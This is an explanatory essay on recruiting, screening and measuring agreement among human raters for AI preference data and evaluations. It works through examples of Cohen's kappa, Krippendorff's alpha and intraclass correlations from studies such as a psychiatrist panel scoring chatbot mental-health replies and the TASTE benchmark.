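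It is harder to say how much of this came from close contact, because between 2019 and 2020 OpenAI also gave raters two options instead of four, began collecting ratings in batches, and hired and dismissed raters itself. Agreement also depends on the items being compared. In the summary project it ranged from about 65 per cent, for the least proficient raters on the hardest comparisons, to about 85 per cent, for the best raters on the easiest. In measuring agreement, Stiennon's team left out ties, while WebGPT counted half an agreement when one rater called a tie and the other made a definite choice.

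### What a test of agreement selects

A candidate may disagree with the researchers because of carelessness, lack of skill or different values, and an agreement score does not distinguish between these. Suppose the researchers and half of the candidates care most about a summary's accuracy, while the other half of the candidates care most about how much it covers. Both groups of candidates are equally careful, but those who favour accuracy match the researchers' choices 80 per cent of the time and those who favour coverage 70 per cent. Everyone rates 50 test items, and the developer keeps those who match on at least 75 per cent, or 38 items.

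About 81 per cent of the accuracy-minded candidates pass, but only 22 per cent of the coverage-minded ones. An evenly split pool therefore produces a panel with nearly four accuracy-minded raters for every coverage-minded one. A longer test makes the imbalance worse, because it measures the difference between the groups more reliably. With 200 items and the same pass mark, the pass rates are about 97 and 7 per cent, a ratio of about 14 to one.

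The InstructGPT figures are some evidence that screening did not make the panel much more like-minded. The screened raters agreed with each other less than the unscreened raters OpenAI hired to test the finished model, whereas a like-minded panel should have agreed more. But OpenAI also chose the screened raters to cover sensitivities about many groups, which may have made them more varied, and the two groups may have rated items of different difficulty.

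Recent projects still screen raters for agreement. *PLLuM* (2025), which describes a family of Polish language models, reports that raters could begin regular work only if they agreed with expert labels often enough. Controversial and toxic prompts went only to raters affiliated with NASK, a research institute involved in the project, who had extra training in ethics and safety. This spared other raters distressing material, but it meant that people from one institution judged the subjects on which the public is most likely to disagree.

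*D2VBench* (2026), a benchmark of everyday value dilemmas, required candidate raters to rate 50 samples and reach a Cohen's kappa of about 0.75 against expert answers. Kappa measures agreement corrected for chance. With two equally common answers, 0.75 means matching the experts on 87.5 per cent of samples. This is a reasonable test of skill if raters only have to identify which values a dilemma involves, but if they have to decide which value should prevail, it screens out candidates who don't share the experts' moral views.

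Agreement with an expert is also an inefficient test of whether someone is paying attention. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, describe a rater who considers a share η of the items carefully and guesses on the rest:

P(rater matches expert) = 1/2 + (η × c) / 2

Here c is the average over all items of 4 × (p − 1/2) × (p_e − 1/2), where p is the chance that a careful rater prefers response A and p_e is the chance that the expert does. For each item, this product is close to 1 when both clearly prefer the same response and close to 0 when either has almost no preference.

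Suppose the choice is close, so that a careful rater and the expert both favour the same response but each choose it only 70 per cent of the time. Then c is 4 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.16. The careful rater matches the expert on 58 per cent of items, and a rater who guesses on a fifth of them matches on 56.4 per cent. The developer would need about 10,000 checked items to tell the two raters apart with a 5 per cent risk of error either way. If the preference is clear, and each chooses the favoured response 95 per cent of the time, the match rates are 90.5 and 82.4 per cent, and about 190 items are enough.

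Liu and colleagues estimated that, for three of the four real preference datasets they examined, a reliable check would take 100 to 500 items per rater even in the best case. They point out that a company with enough expert time for this could have the experts do the rating instead.

One proposed check is to give each rater some items twice and see whether the answers match. If a careful rater repeats their choice 95 per cent of the time, one who guesses on a fifth of the items will do so 86 per cent of the time, and about 110 repeated items are enough to tell the two apart. The test does not penalise unusual opinions, but it can miss a consistent shortcut, because a rater who always picks the longer response will get a perfect score.

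Removing raters who disagree with the researchers may not improve the model. Stiennon and colleagues found that leaving out workers with lower agreement rates did not help the reward model. Including low-confidence ratings also worked better than omitting them. One likely reason is that a rater who agrees with the researchers 65 per cent of the time still does better than chance, so removing that rater discards information as well as error. But OpenAI had already dismissed its weakest performers, so the result does not show that a panel should keep everyone.

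### What discussion adds and removes

Discussion can correct mistakes. If one rater points out that a summary has swapped two names, the others will probably change their ratings. But raters may change their minds because a colleague is more senior, more persistent or better at arguing. Either could explain the researchers' 95 per cent agreement after discussion. OpenAI did not report checking the agreed choices against any outside standard, and for many summaries there was none.

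One of its examples concerned a post by a woman who was anxious about shopping for a wedding dress. One summary covered several of her worries but wrongly claimed that she doubted whether to try on dresses at all. The other was accurate but mentioned only her fear of crying and offending her future mother-in-law. Four raters chose the broader summary and three chose the accurate one. They could have split this way without anyone misreading the post or the summaries. A discussion could have persuaded all seven that accuracy matters more, but they would then have adopted a policy for judging summaries.

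Strict instructions can have the same effect. Kraus and Kroll describe how researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, focused on getting raters to agree about violence on television. The raters did agree, but the resulting scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category of violence as the crime drama *Walker, Texas Ranger*, a judgement few viewers would share.

Discussion also makes extra raters less useful. When OpenAI took the majority choice of three summary raters, agreement with the researchers rose from 72 to 77 per cent. If each rater had independently matched the researchers on 72 per cent of items, the majority would have matched on 81 per cent, so the raters must have departed from the researchers' view on some of the same items. Once three raters have discussed an item and settled on one answer, their majority is the same as any one of their votes,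 so the developer has paid for three ratings but can count them only as one considered judgement.

### Choices for a small panel

Whether to screen raters for skill or opinion depends on whose standard they should apply. A company that wants its own standard applied can fairly reject people who do not share it, but a test of knowledge is safer when the standard is a profession's. *A Good Talk Does not Look Like a Summary, It Teaches You!* (2026), a study of videos that explain research papers, required raters to answer seven of ten background questions correctly before they judged the videos.

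A developer who wants to learn a population's preferences should test raters only on whether they understand the task and do it carefully. The Community Alignment project, described in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, let raters hold any opinion they could explain, and gave each of them ten practice tasks. A group's work could move to the main phase only after the group had passed 85 per cent of its attention tests and reviewers had rated at least 85 per cent of its written reasons as medium or high quality.

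It is usually better for raters to rate before discussing, because this preserves their original disagreement, which nobody can reconstruct later. Kunilovskaya and colleagues did this when they built a reference set for their audit. After pilot rounds and group discussion of the categories, at least two people examined each paper independently. They then compared answers and discussed disagreements, and a third person settled any that remained. This approach is expensive; the researchers put the staff cost at about €6,300 for 72 rating tasks.

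A developer who follows this order can train on the agreed answers if the target is a company's standard, or on the original ratings if the target is a population. Group discussion is best limited to practice items, although even that will probably make later ratings more alike.

Similar raters are easier to instruct and more consistent, which suits applying a company's standard, while varied raters help a developer discover what the company has overlooked. A developer can also match raters to the expected users, as Kraus and Kroll did when they chose a filter for an AI question-answering feature at a technology company. They matched 80 participants to those users by language, education, age and country. The participants agreed only modestly beyond chance about which questions called for a subjective or value-based answer, but most leaned towards saying that a question did, which was enough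 to choose the stricter filter.

A panel of five can't match a population on many characteristics, so the developer has to decide which differences matter most. For a medical chatbot, a cautious doctor and a less cautious one may reveal more than two doctors of different ages who would give the same answers. The screening test can help to find raters who differ in these ways. The developer can ask careful candidates to explain their choices, and hire some who disagree with the researchers but give good reasons.

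## Measuring how far the raters agree

A developer can measure agreement only on items that at least two raters have judged, such as those in the shared pool of OpenAI's summary project. The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of these items on which two raters gave the same answer. It can make raters look reliable just because one answer is much more common than the other.

### Correcting for chance

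Suppose two raters check 100 responses from a medical chatbot and mark each one safe or unsafe.

| | Rater 2: safe | Rater 2: unsafe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1: safe | 89 | 5 | 94 |
| Rater 1: unsafe | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Total | 94 | 6 | 100 |

They agree on 90 responses. But each rater calls 94 per cent of the responses safe, so if both had handed out their labels at random they would still have agreed on "safe" 0.94 × 0.94, or 88.36 per cent, of the time and on "unsafe" 0.06 × 0.06, or 0.36 per cent. Chance alone would therefore produce 88.72 per cent agreement. Cohen's kappa compares the agreement above chance with the most that was possible:

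κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e) = (0.90 − 0.8872) / (1 − 0.8872) = 0.11

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The low value reflects a real problem, because the raters agreed on only one of the 11 responses that at least one of them marked as unsafe. If both raters had called 45 responses safe and 45 unsafe, and disagreed on the other 10, the same 90 per cent agreement would have given a kappa of 0.80.

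*Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) gives a real example, although it compares an AI judge's labels with one person's. The judge matched the person's safety-risk labels 72.2 per cent of the time, but always giving the most common label would have matched them 79.6 per cent of the time. Kappa was 0.14, and the judge missed all 11 cases the person had labelled as risky.

Kappa is unstable when one answer is rare. Moving a single response in the table from "both safe" to "both unsafe" would double kappa to 0.23. A developer can avoid this by measuring agreement on a more balanced sample. In the reliability study for *EmbodiSafety* (2026), a benchmark of how AI systems that act in the physical world handle risks, two experts scored 300 responses to one type of task and settled on 144 passes and 156 failures. The researchers calculated human agreement from the experts' initial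 judgements; after the two had resolved their differences, the score would have been perfect and meaningless.

Ties cause another difficulty. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 computer science students judge 720 items from Anthropic's preference data, with two students per item. The students chose between two responses, with "no preference" allowed, and at another time scored each response separately from 1 to 5. The researchers then inferred the students' preferences from these scores.

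| Measure | Direct choice | Choice inferred from scores |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer | 59% | 54% |
| Same answer, or at least one rater had no preference | 81% | 86% |
| Weighted kappa | 0.40 | 0.38 |

Direct choice looks better on the first measure and worse on the second. Weighted kappa, which counts two opposite choices as a more serious disagreement than a choice and a tie, shows hardly any difference. A developer who reads only that "raters agreed 81 per cent of the time" can't tell whether that is good agreement.

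Dsouza and Kovatchev also found that the items with large disagreements in one format were mostly different from those in the other, so a developer can't assume that an item raters disagree on is inherently ambiguous. When they removed the items with large disagreements, kappa for direct choices rose from 0.40 to 0.64, and they regard the remaining data as high quality. But removing disagreements is bound to raise a measure of agreement, even though the raters are no more reliable than before.

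### More than two raters

Cohen's kappa compares two raters who have judged the same items. Krippendorff's alpha works for any number of raters, allows for missing ratings, and can take account of how far apart two scores are:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the average disagreement between ratings of the same item. D_e is the average disagreement between two ratings picked at random from the whole dataset. For numerical scores, the usual measure of disagreement is the squared difference. Alpha is 1 if raters always agree, 0 if ratings of the same item differ as much on average as ratings picked at random, and negative if they differ more. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) follows the convention that an alpha of at least 0.80 is good and that data with an alpha below 0.67 are too unreliable to support conclusions.

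A negative alpha can come from raters having opposite preferences or from differences in leniency, a rater's habit of scoring everything higher or lower than others do. Suppose one rater gives every response a 4 and another gives every response a 2. Their ratings of the same response always differ by 2 points, so D_o is 2², or 4. Two ratings picked at random from a large dataset come from the same rater half the time and then don't differ, so D_e is half of 4, or 2. Alpha is 1 − 4/2, or −1, although neither rater has shown any preference between the responses. Kappa would be 0, because its chance level is based on each rater's own scoring habits. With three raters, alpha can't fall much below −0.5.

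### The two intraclass correlations

An intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variance in ratings that comes from a common source. In this section the source is always the item. A high ICC therefore means that scores vary mainly because some responses are better than others, and a low one means that they vary mainly for other reasons. For a single rater,

ICC = V_item / (V_item + V_rater + V_rest)

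V_item is the variance between responses, V_rater is the variance in leniency between raters, and V_rest is the remaining variance, including one rater's particular dislike of one response and plain inconsistency. This version is called ICC(2,1). ICC(2,k), the version for the average of k raters, divides the last two variances by k because averaging partly cancels out raters' individual differences and inconsistencies.

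If V_item is 0.3, V_rater 0.2 and V_rest 0.5, the ICC is 0.30 for one rater and 0.56 for the average of three. By one common convention, an ICC below 0.40 is poor, 0.40 to 0.59 fair, 0.60 to 0.74 good, and 0.75 or more excellent.

The ICC depends on the items as well as the raters. If the developer tests the same raters on responses of more even quality, so that V_item is only 0.05, the ICC for one rater falls from 0.30 to 0.07. The raters disagree no more than before, but differences in quality between responses now account for less of the variation in scores. The medical chatbot's rare unsafe answers caused the same problem for kappa.

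### Three psychiatrists and 360 responses

Jafari and colleagues tested whether qualified experts agree on how an AI model should respond to people with mental health problems. They wrote prompts covering conditions from ADHD to psychosis, at different levels of severity and directness, and collected 90 responses from each of four models: GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2. Three certified psychiatrists, all trained in the United States, scored the 360 responses from 1 to 5 on eight factors. The researchers chose psychiatrists who differed in specialty, theoretical approach and the types of patient they treat.

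The psychiatrists first attended a 90-minute calibration session, where they discussed the scales and what each score meant, practised on other examples and talked about where they differed. They then rated the responses independently, without knowing which model had written each one.

| Factor | ICC, one rater | ICC, mean of three | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and ethical disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 | −0.203 |
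| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 0.366 | −0.014 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 0.406 | −0.001 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.434 | 0.067 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | 0.435 | −0.024 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.507 | 0.062 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.532 | 0.131 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 | 0.209 |
| All factors pooled | 0.269 | 0.525 | 0.147 |

The single-rater ICCs are all poor, and the alphas are all far below 0.67. Psychiatrists don't always agree on diagnoses either, even when they can talk to the patient. In field trials of DSM-5, the profession's diagnostic manual, kappa ranged from 0.20 to 0.78 depending on the condition. Agreement in the study is still at the low end of what those trials would suggest.

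Agreement was worst for boundaries, meaning how clearly a response explains the limits of an AI model. Alpha was negative, mostly because the psychiatrists differed in leniency. Psychiatrist A gave an average of 3.82 and Psychiatrist C an average of 2.13, with C giving a 2 to 332 of the 360 responses (92 per cent). Jafari and colleagues interpret the negative alpha as showing that when one rater scored high, others systematically scored low, and they point out that when A gave a 4, C gave a 2 in 96 per cent of cases. But C also gave a 2 to 89 per cent of the other responses, so C's score had little to do with A's. The single-rater ICC for boundaries is also slightly positive, which would be unlikely if the psychiatrists had ranked the responses in opposite orders.

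The interviews showed that both psychiatrists understood the scale, but that their scores differed because they had different rules for what a chatbot should tell its users. C gave a high score only if the response explicitly reminded users that they were talking to an AI and not a professional, and was surprised how few did. A was satisfied if a response did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

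Each psychiatrist also described a broader outlook:

- **A put safety first.** A's opening question about any response was "could this hurt someone?" A response that avoided harm generally passed, even if it did little to help.
- **B cared most about engagement.** For B, a safe response could still fail if it was so cold that the user closed the chat and never sought help.
- **C emphasised culture and context.** A response might suit one community and be wrong for another, and C thought that a model which can't know its user's circumstances should be open about its limits.

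These accounts come from one interview with each person after the scoring, so they could partly be rationalisations. C's account of the boundaries scores is the most convincing because it fits a distinctive pattern. The outlooks explain the other factors less precisely. B's scores for empathy and boundaries had a correlation of 0.90, compared with 0.40 for A and 0.05 for C, so B may have been scoring a general impression of each response. Each psychiatrist rated each response only once, so nobody can tell how much of the disagreement came from inconsistency in each psychiatrist's own scoring.

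The two harm factors need particular caution because Jafari and colleagues define 5 as the best score on every factor, but later treat high harm scores as a sign of more harm. C's averages were 4.73 for severity and 4.78 for likelihood. If 5 meant the most harm, C would have rated nearly every response close to the worst possible. It seems more likely that C considered most of them harmless. In that case, C was strict about boundaries but lenient about harm, and the ICCs for harm may be low partly because few responses were harmful.

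The psychiatrists disagreed more about responses to suicidal users than about responses to users with ADHD. The mean absolute deviation, which is the average distance of the three scores from their mean, was 0.598 for suicide and 0.461 for ADHD. Scores of 3, 4 and 5 have a deviation of 0.67, and scores of 4, 4 and 5 have one of 0.44. Responses that might reinforce hallucinations had a slightly higher deviation than suicide, 0.602, although the paper's abstract puts suicide and self-harm first. The difference between suicide and ADHD was statistically significant (p = 0.022), but ten categories make 45 possible pairs, so this is weaker evidence than it seems unless the researchers chose the pair in advance.

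Jafari and colleagues doubt that more calibration would help, because long discussions might only produce conformity and settling the disputes would require someone to give up a defensible clinical philosophy. That is a good argument if the target is a profession's standard. But a company entitled to set its own standard could resolve much of the dispute over boundaries by adding one sentence to the instructions, saying whether a response must state that it comes from an AI. The company could find where such a sentence is needed by calculating agreement separately for each factor, as the researchers advise, since a pooled figure would hide where the raters disagree.

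### What more raters would add

The pooled single-rater ICC of 0.269 means that about 27 per cent of the variance in one psychiatrist's scores came from differences between the items. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts the ICC for the average of k raters from the ICC for one:

ICC_k = k × ICC_1 / (1 + (k − 1) × ICC_1)

For three raters this is 3 × 0.269 / (1 + 2 × 0.269), or 0.525, which matches the figure in the study. To find how many raters a given reliability requires, a developer can rearrange the formula:

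k = ICC_k × (1 − ICC_1) / (ICC_1 × (1 − ICC_k))

The panel would need nine psychiatrists to reach an ICC of 0.75, because k is 0.75 × 0.731 / (0.269 × 0.25), or 8.2. The number varies by factor, with eight raters needed for active listening and 32 for boundaries.

The pooled figure may slightly overstate the agreement between raters. It is higher than the eight separate ICCs' average of 0.21, probably because the psychiatrists agreed that responses did better on some factors than others. An ICC of 0.21 would require 12 raters. The formula also assumes that the new raters come from the same pool as the old ones and judge independently, without discussing the items first.

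A higher ICC means the average is more repeatable, so a second panel of nine similar psychiatrists would produce much the same scores, but it doesn't mean the average is correct. Suppose half of all psychiatrists share A's view of boundaries and would give a response 4, and half share C's and would give it 2. As the panel grows, the average gets closer to 3, a score that nobody would have given. The developer will have measured the profession's average opinion accurately, but a model trained on it will follow neither A's standard nor C's.

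The psychiatrists could also all make the same mistake. Jafari and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which clinicians' judgements of suicide risk were only slightly better than chance. If psychiatrists misjudge which replies help a suicidal person, adding more of them will make the ratings more consistent without correcting the error.

Three raters also cannot show how much psychiatrists in general differ. The 95 per cent interval around the pooled ICC is narrow, from 0.245 to 0.293, because the study has thousands of scores. But all the scores come from the same three people, and no recalculation can show how a fourth would have scored. If the three were a random sample and leniency followed a normal distribution, the true spread of leniency among psychiatrists could be from about half to six times the spread observed. With ten psychiatrists, the range would shrink to 0.7 to 1.8 times.

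It is just as hard to tell how common each outlook is. One of the three psychiatrists insisted on an explicit disclaimer. Even if the three had been a random sample, that result would be compatible with a true share anywhere from 1 to 91 per cent, and in fact the researchers chose them to differ from one another. Jafari and colleagues therefore call their result an existence proof, meaning it shows that qualified people can disagree this much after training, but not that they usually do.

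### How disagreement limits a model's score

Agreement among people also affects how well a model can score when its judgements are tested against theirs. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested whether AI models could predict which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher would prefer. It estimated that human researchers would match the benchmark's answers 77 per cent of the time. The best of 19 models, Anthropic's Fable 5, scored 60 per cent.

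Another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions. Ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in AI safety rated the proposals, with four researchers on each question. They scored each proposal from 1 to 5 and stated their confidence, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. They had about six minutes per proposal on their own and another four for discussion.

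At first, one researcher's preference matched those of the two researchers in the other discussion pair 53 per cent of the time, barely above the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Baig and colleagues raised this to 68 per cent by using only scores that researchers had revised after discussion and were strongly confident in.

Confidence seems to have mattered more than discussion. Across all confidence levels, agreement with the other pair was 49 per cent after discussion, slightly lower than before. Among strongly confident judgements it rose from 59 to 68 per cent, but each group had only 65 to 76 comparisons, so the rise could be due to chance. Comparing raters with people outside their conversation is a better test of discussion than checking whether two people agree after talking to each other.

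Recordings of the discussions suggest why agreement was so low. An AI model classified 32 per cent of the disagreements as arising because a researcher had misread the proposal, both found it confusing, or one didn't know of relevant earlier work. It attributed another 23 per cent to different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalise, and 21 per cent to differences in the weight researchers gave to importance, tractability and novelty. Discussion can correct misreadings but can't settle disagreements over predictions about future AI.

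For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals that a strongly confident researcher had scored at least two points apart, and limited each proposal to ten pairs, which left 92 pairs. Often no other researcher had scored both proposals in a pair, so to estimate human performance they took a score for each proposal from a member of the other discussion pair and compared the two scores. This method produced the 77 per cent figure. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83 per cent.

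A model could score somewhat higher than the 77 per cent rate at which researchers agree with each other. Suppose that for every pair of proposals, 87 out of 100 researchers would prefer the same one. Two researchers picked at random would agree 0.87² + 0.13², or 77 per cent, of the time. A model that always chose the majority's favourite would match a random researcher 87 per cent of the time, and no model could do better without information about whose answer it was predicting.

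But if researchers were unanimous on 54 per cent of the pairs and evenly split on the rest, two of them would also agree 77 per cent of the time, and the best possible model would score only 77 per cent. So when human agreement is 77 per cent, the highest score a model can achieve is between 77 and 87 per cent. This range is approximate for TASTE, because its answers come from unusually confident researchers. With the original agreement of 53 per cent, the limit would have been between 53 and 62 per cent, so even a perfect predictor of expert opinion would have scored little better than chance.

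Selecting clear cases made the benchmark usable, but a high score would therefore be weak evidence of how well a model judges proposals that researchers disagree about.

Fable 5's score of 60 per cent is uncertain and could be due to luck. Baig and colleagues put the margin of error for each model at roughly 10 percentage points, based on 92 pairs. If 19 models guessed independently, the best of them would be expected to score about 60 per cent. Some evidence suggests that Fable 5 was doing more than guessing, because its score rose from 48 to 60 per cent as it spent more effort on reasoning, and it improved similarly when it scored proposals one at a time.

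Some of the model's errors were systematic. Baig and colleagues told both the researchers and the models not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question, but the models often judged on that basis anyway. Fable 5 scored 69 per cent on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies a score well below half on the 18 pairs that shared a question. With the question hidden, models improved by 17 points on those 18 pairs. A single agreement figure would not have shown that much of the disagreement came from one wrong criterion rather than generally poor judgement.

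Agreement among raters limits a model's score only when human opinion supplies the answers. Baig and colleagues list other tests of research judgement that take their answers from citation counts, publication or the results of experiments. A model could in principle outscore the experts on such a test, because disagreeing with them does not count as an error.

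## Telling unstable answers from real differences of value

A low agreement score can't show whether raters hold different values or are inconsistent. The psychiatrists' study can't show this either, because each psychiatrist scored each reply only once. A developer who mistakes inconsistency for a difference of values will train a model on noise, while one who makes the opposite mistake will discard a view that some users may share.

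### Four causes and their remedies

In *Position*, a paper for the machine learning conference ICML, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should check whether ratings express preferences at all before deciding how to combine them. The table adapts their categories.

| Cause of disagreement | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | A rater skims two long answers and clicks one | Better working conditions, attention checks or a different rater |
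| A judgement made up on the spot | A rater has never considered whether a chatbot should assess a celebrity's character | More time and context, or treating the answer as a weak preference |
| A different reading of the question | One rater takes "helpful" to mean informative, another takes it to mean comforting | Clearer instructions |
| A settled difference of value | Two raters understand the same trade-off between caution and usefulness but weigh it differently | Choosing whose judgement is the target, or keeping both answers |

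The second row draws on decades of survey research. In a 1964 study, Converse found that people who answered the same political questions months apart often gave almost unrelated answers. Some people answer a question they have no opinion about to cooperate or to avoid seeming ignorant. Ghafouri and colleagues call such answers non-attitudes. A "constructed preference", in their terms, is a judgement that someone builds from whatever considerations come to mind, and it carries some information. For example, a person who would choose response A in 75 per cent of contexts has a weak preference for A, which a model can reasonably learn.

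### Asking the same question twice

The basic test is to show raters some items again later. Krippendorff called a rater's consistency with themselves "stability" and agreement between raters "reproducibility". *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) points out that poor stability also lowers reproducibility.

Suppose Ana and Ben choose between two responses on 100 items and disagree on 40. A month later they rate the same items and again disagree on 40. Ana repeats all her answers, but Ben changes some of his.

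| | Ben agrees with Ana in round 2 | Ben disagrees with Ana in round 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben agreed with Ana in round 1 | 36 | 24 | 60 |
| Ben disagreed with Ana in round 1 | 24 | 16 | 40 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

Ben gave the same answer twice on only 52 items (36 + 16). Of the 40 original disagreements, 16 survived, as expected if Ben had a 60 per cent chance of agreeing with Ana each time. Nothing here suggests that he holds an opposing view. If Ben had repeated all his answers, agreement between the raters would still be 60 per cent, but all 40 disagreements would have survived, and the developer would have good reason to ask what the two see differently.

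If raters don't remember their earlier answers and their tendencies stay the same, the two kinds of disagreement are related by a simple formula:

disagreement between the raters − average disagreement of each rater with themselves = average of (p − q)²

Here p and q are the two raters' chances of choosing response A on an item. The result is 0 when both have the same tendencies, however inconsistent their answers are. Ana never disagrees with herself and Ben disagrees with himself 48 per cent of the time, an average of 24 per cent. Subtracting this from the 40 per cent of the time they disagree with each other gives 0.16. If Ben were also consistent and they still disagreed 40 per cent of the time, the result would be 0.40.

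Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5 to 8 per cent of each rater's items, with at least 20 others in between, and say that 15 to 20 repeats per rater are enough. That many can catch a rater who answers at random, but they are too few for most other purposes. A rater who matches 16 of 20 earlier answers could have a true consistency rate of about 58 to 92 per cent. If five raters judge 2,000 items each, repeating 5 per cent gives 100 repeats per rater, which narrows the range to about 71 to 87 per cent for the same share of matches. At 50 cents a rating, the repeats add $250 to a cost of $5,000.

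Real raters usually fall between Ana and Ben. In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. In each session, six of the choices came up twice, with the patients' positions and the order of their details shuffled. The 404 people who completed at least three sessions gave something other than their usual answer about 6 to 20 per cent of the time, depending on the choice. They were most consistent when seven details favoured one patient and only one favoured the other. An earlier study with ten sessions, *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), found that answers to controversial cases changed 10 to 18 per cent of the time.

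Carelessness can't explain all of this. In both studies, slower decisions tended to be less stable, whereas a careless rater would usually hurry. Some participants in the larger study also came to rely on fewer details about the patients. They may have been tired, or making the choices may have helped them work out what mattered to them. Keswani and colleagues could not tell which from the choices alone. When training a model, a developer should ignore a shift caused by fatigue but might want to follow one that came from reflection. Models trained on one person's choices had error rates about 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable one.

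Raters can also change together. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators twice scored 250 texts for how subjective they were. Their first scores barely correlated with each other, but their second scores correlated at 0.68, more strongly than either annotator's own first and second scores did. Separate lapses of attention would not produce that pattern. The annotators had probably come to understand the scale in the same way, so discarding them for inconsistency would have removed raters who had learned the task.

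### Changing how the question is asked

A rater who tends to pick the response on the left will look consistent if the repeats use the same layout. To check for this, a developer can show half of the repeats in their original order and half in reverse. If raters pick the same response again in 90 per cent of the first group and 75 per cent of the second, position probably explains most of the difference.

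In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters scored the similarity of two AI responses on a five-point scale. When they saw a pair again with the responses in reverse order, every new score was within one point of the old one. Agreement between raters was much lower, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.33 for similarity of meaning and 0.61 for similarity of form. Raters who are each consistent but apply different standards would produce this pattern, though one point is a wide margin on a five-point scale.

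Rewording the prompt without changing the request shows whether a judgement depends on what the user is asking for or on how it is worded. Ghafouri and colleagues give a similar rule for rewording the question put to raters. "Is this response accurate?" and "Is this response accurate and complete?" are different questions, so a rater who answers them differently isn't necessarily being inconsistent.

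Repeats, swaps and rewording don't show whether a rater has understood the question differently, because a rater who thinks "helpful" means informative will think so every time. The developer has to ask for reasons, but people can give reasons for choices they never made. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), 50 people compared AI responses, and in 200 trials the researchers secretly switched the chosen response with the rejected one. Participants noticed only 9 per cent of the switches, and some justified the response they had turned down. A stated reason is more convincing if it predicts the rater's choices on new items.

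The last test is to offer "no preference", since a forced choice can make people look opposed when they would accept either response. In Dsouza and Kovatchev's study of students judging Anthropic's preference data, more than half of the disagreements over direct choices involved a student who had no preference. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, let raters accept any number of responses. Twenty Malaysians took part, and three of them judged the three responses to each prompt. For 85 of the 107 prompts (79 per cent), a majority accepted at least two responses. To show how more than one answer can be acceptable, they give the date of Malaysia's independence, which could be 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed.

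Chua and colleagues argue that the responses a single-winner system discards often reflect coherent local or cultural points of view. The 79 per cent figure is weak evidence for that, because participants accepted 65 per cent of all responses, and random acceptance at that rate would have produced about 80 per cent. But the study does show how often a forced choice would have hidden that people found several answers acceptable.

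### Conflicting ratings in PRISM and PluriHarms

Few public datasets include deliberate repeat ratings, so Ghafouri and colleagues looked for similar prompts that the same person had rated. They used two datasets. PRISM contains chatbot conversations scored by people from many countries. *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) contains scores from 100 people who each rated the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100.

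Ghafouri and colleagues used a language model to measure how similar two prompts were in meaning, on a scale where 1 meant identical prompts. They called two ratings inconsistent if the same person's scores for two similar prompts differed by at least 15 points out of 100.

| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity required | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Pairs of ratings | 683 | 673 |
| Inconsistent pairs | 136 (19.9%) | 240 (35.7%) |
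| Median rater's own rate | 56.4% | 36.7% |

The PRISM result is hard to interpret because an appendix, using the same similarity threshold, lists 43,933 pairs, 54.9 per cent of them inconsistent. Also, not all the inconsistent pairs show people contradicting themselves. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs in the main analysis, 135 had identical prompts, but only 65 had identical responses. In the other 71, people scored different responses, and one may have been better than the other.

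In 44 pairs, the prompt, response and model were identical. These pairs are much better evidence of instability, and their scores differed by 35 points on average. One person gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as mistakes about the task and one as a real but unsettled opinion.

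The researchers classed all 18 pairs involving greetings and similar small talk as non-attitudes, but that follows largely from their method, since they asked whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. They also examined only conflicting ratings, so a developer can't turn the 44 into a rate without knowing how many identical exchanges people scored consistently.

The PluriHarms figure comes from just seven pairs of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that the two prompts were equivalent in three pairs, but that one prompt deserved a higher harm score in the other four. For example, one of those four pairs contained a question about how a school recorded its students' grades and a question about what personal details it kept about them. Of the 240 conflicts, 106 came from these four pairs and matched the researchers' own judgment of which prompt deserved the higher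 score.

The three equivalent pairs are a better test. In 16.7 per cent of cases, a rater's scores for the two versions differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a differently worded version. But on average, raters scored the first version about 15 points higher, so many of them may have seen a real difference. The two versions of a question about finding security flaws in an app had almost the same average score, yet 22 per cent of raters scored them more than 30 points apart. These differences look more like instability because they went in both directions.

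### What the filter removed

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that filtering out inconsistent raters flipped the majority harm label for 18.6 per cent of prompts. For this they used a different definition of inconsistency. They grouped the PluriHarms prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated a ratio for each rater and theme:

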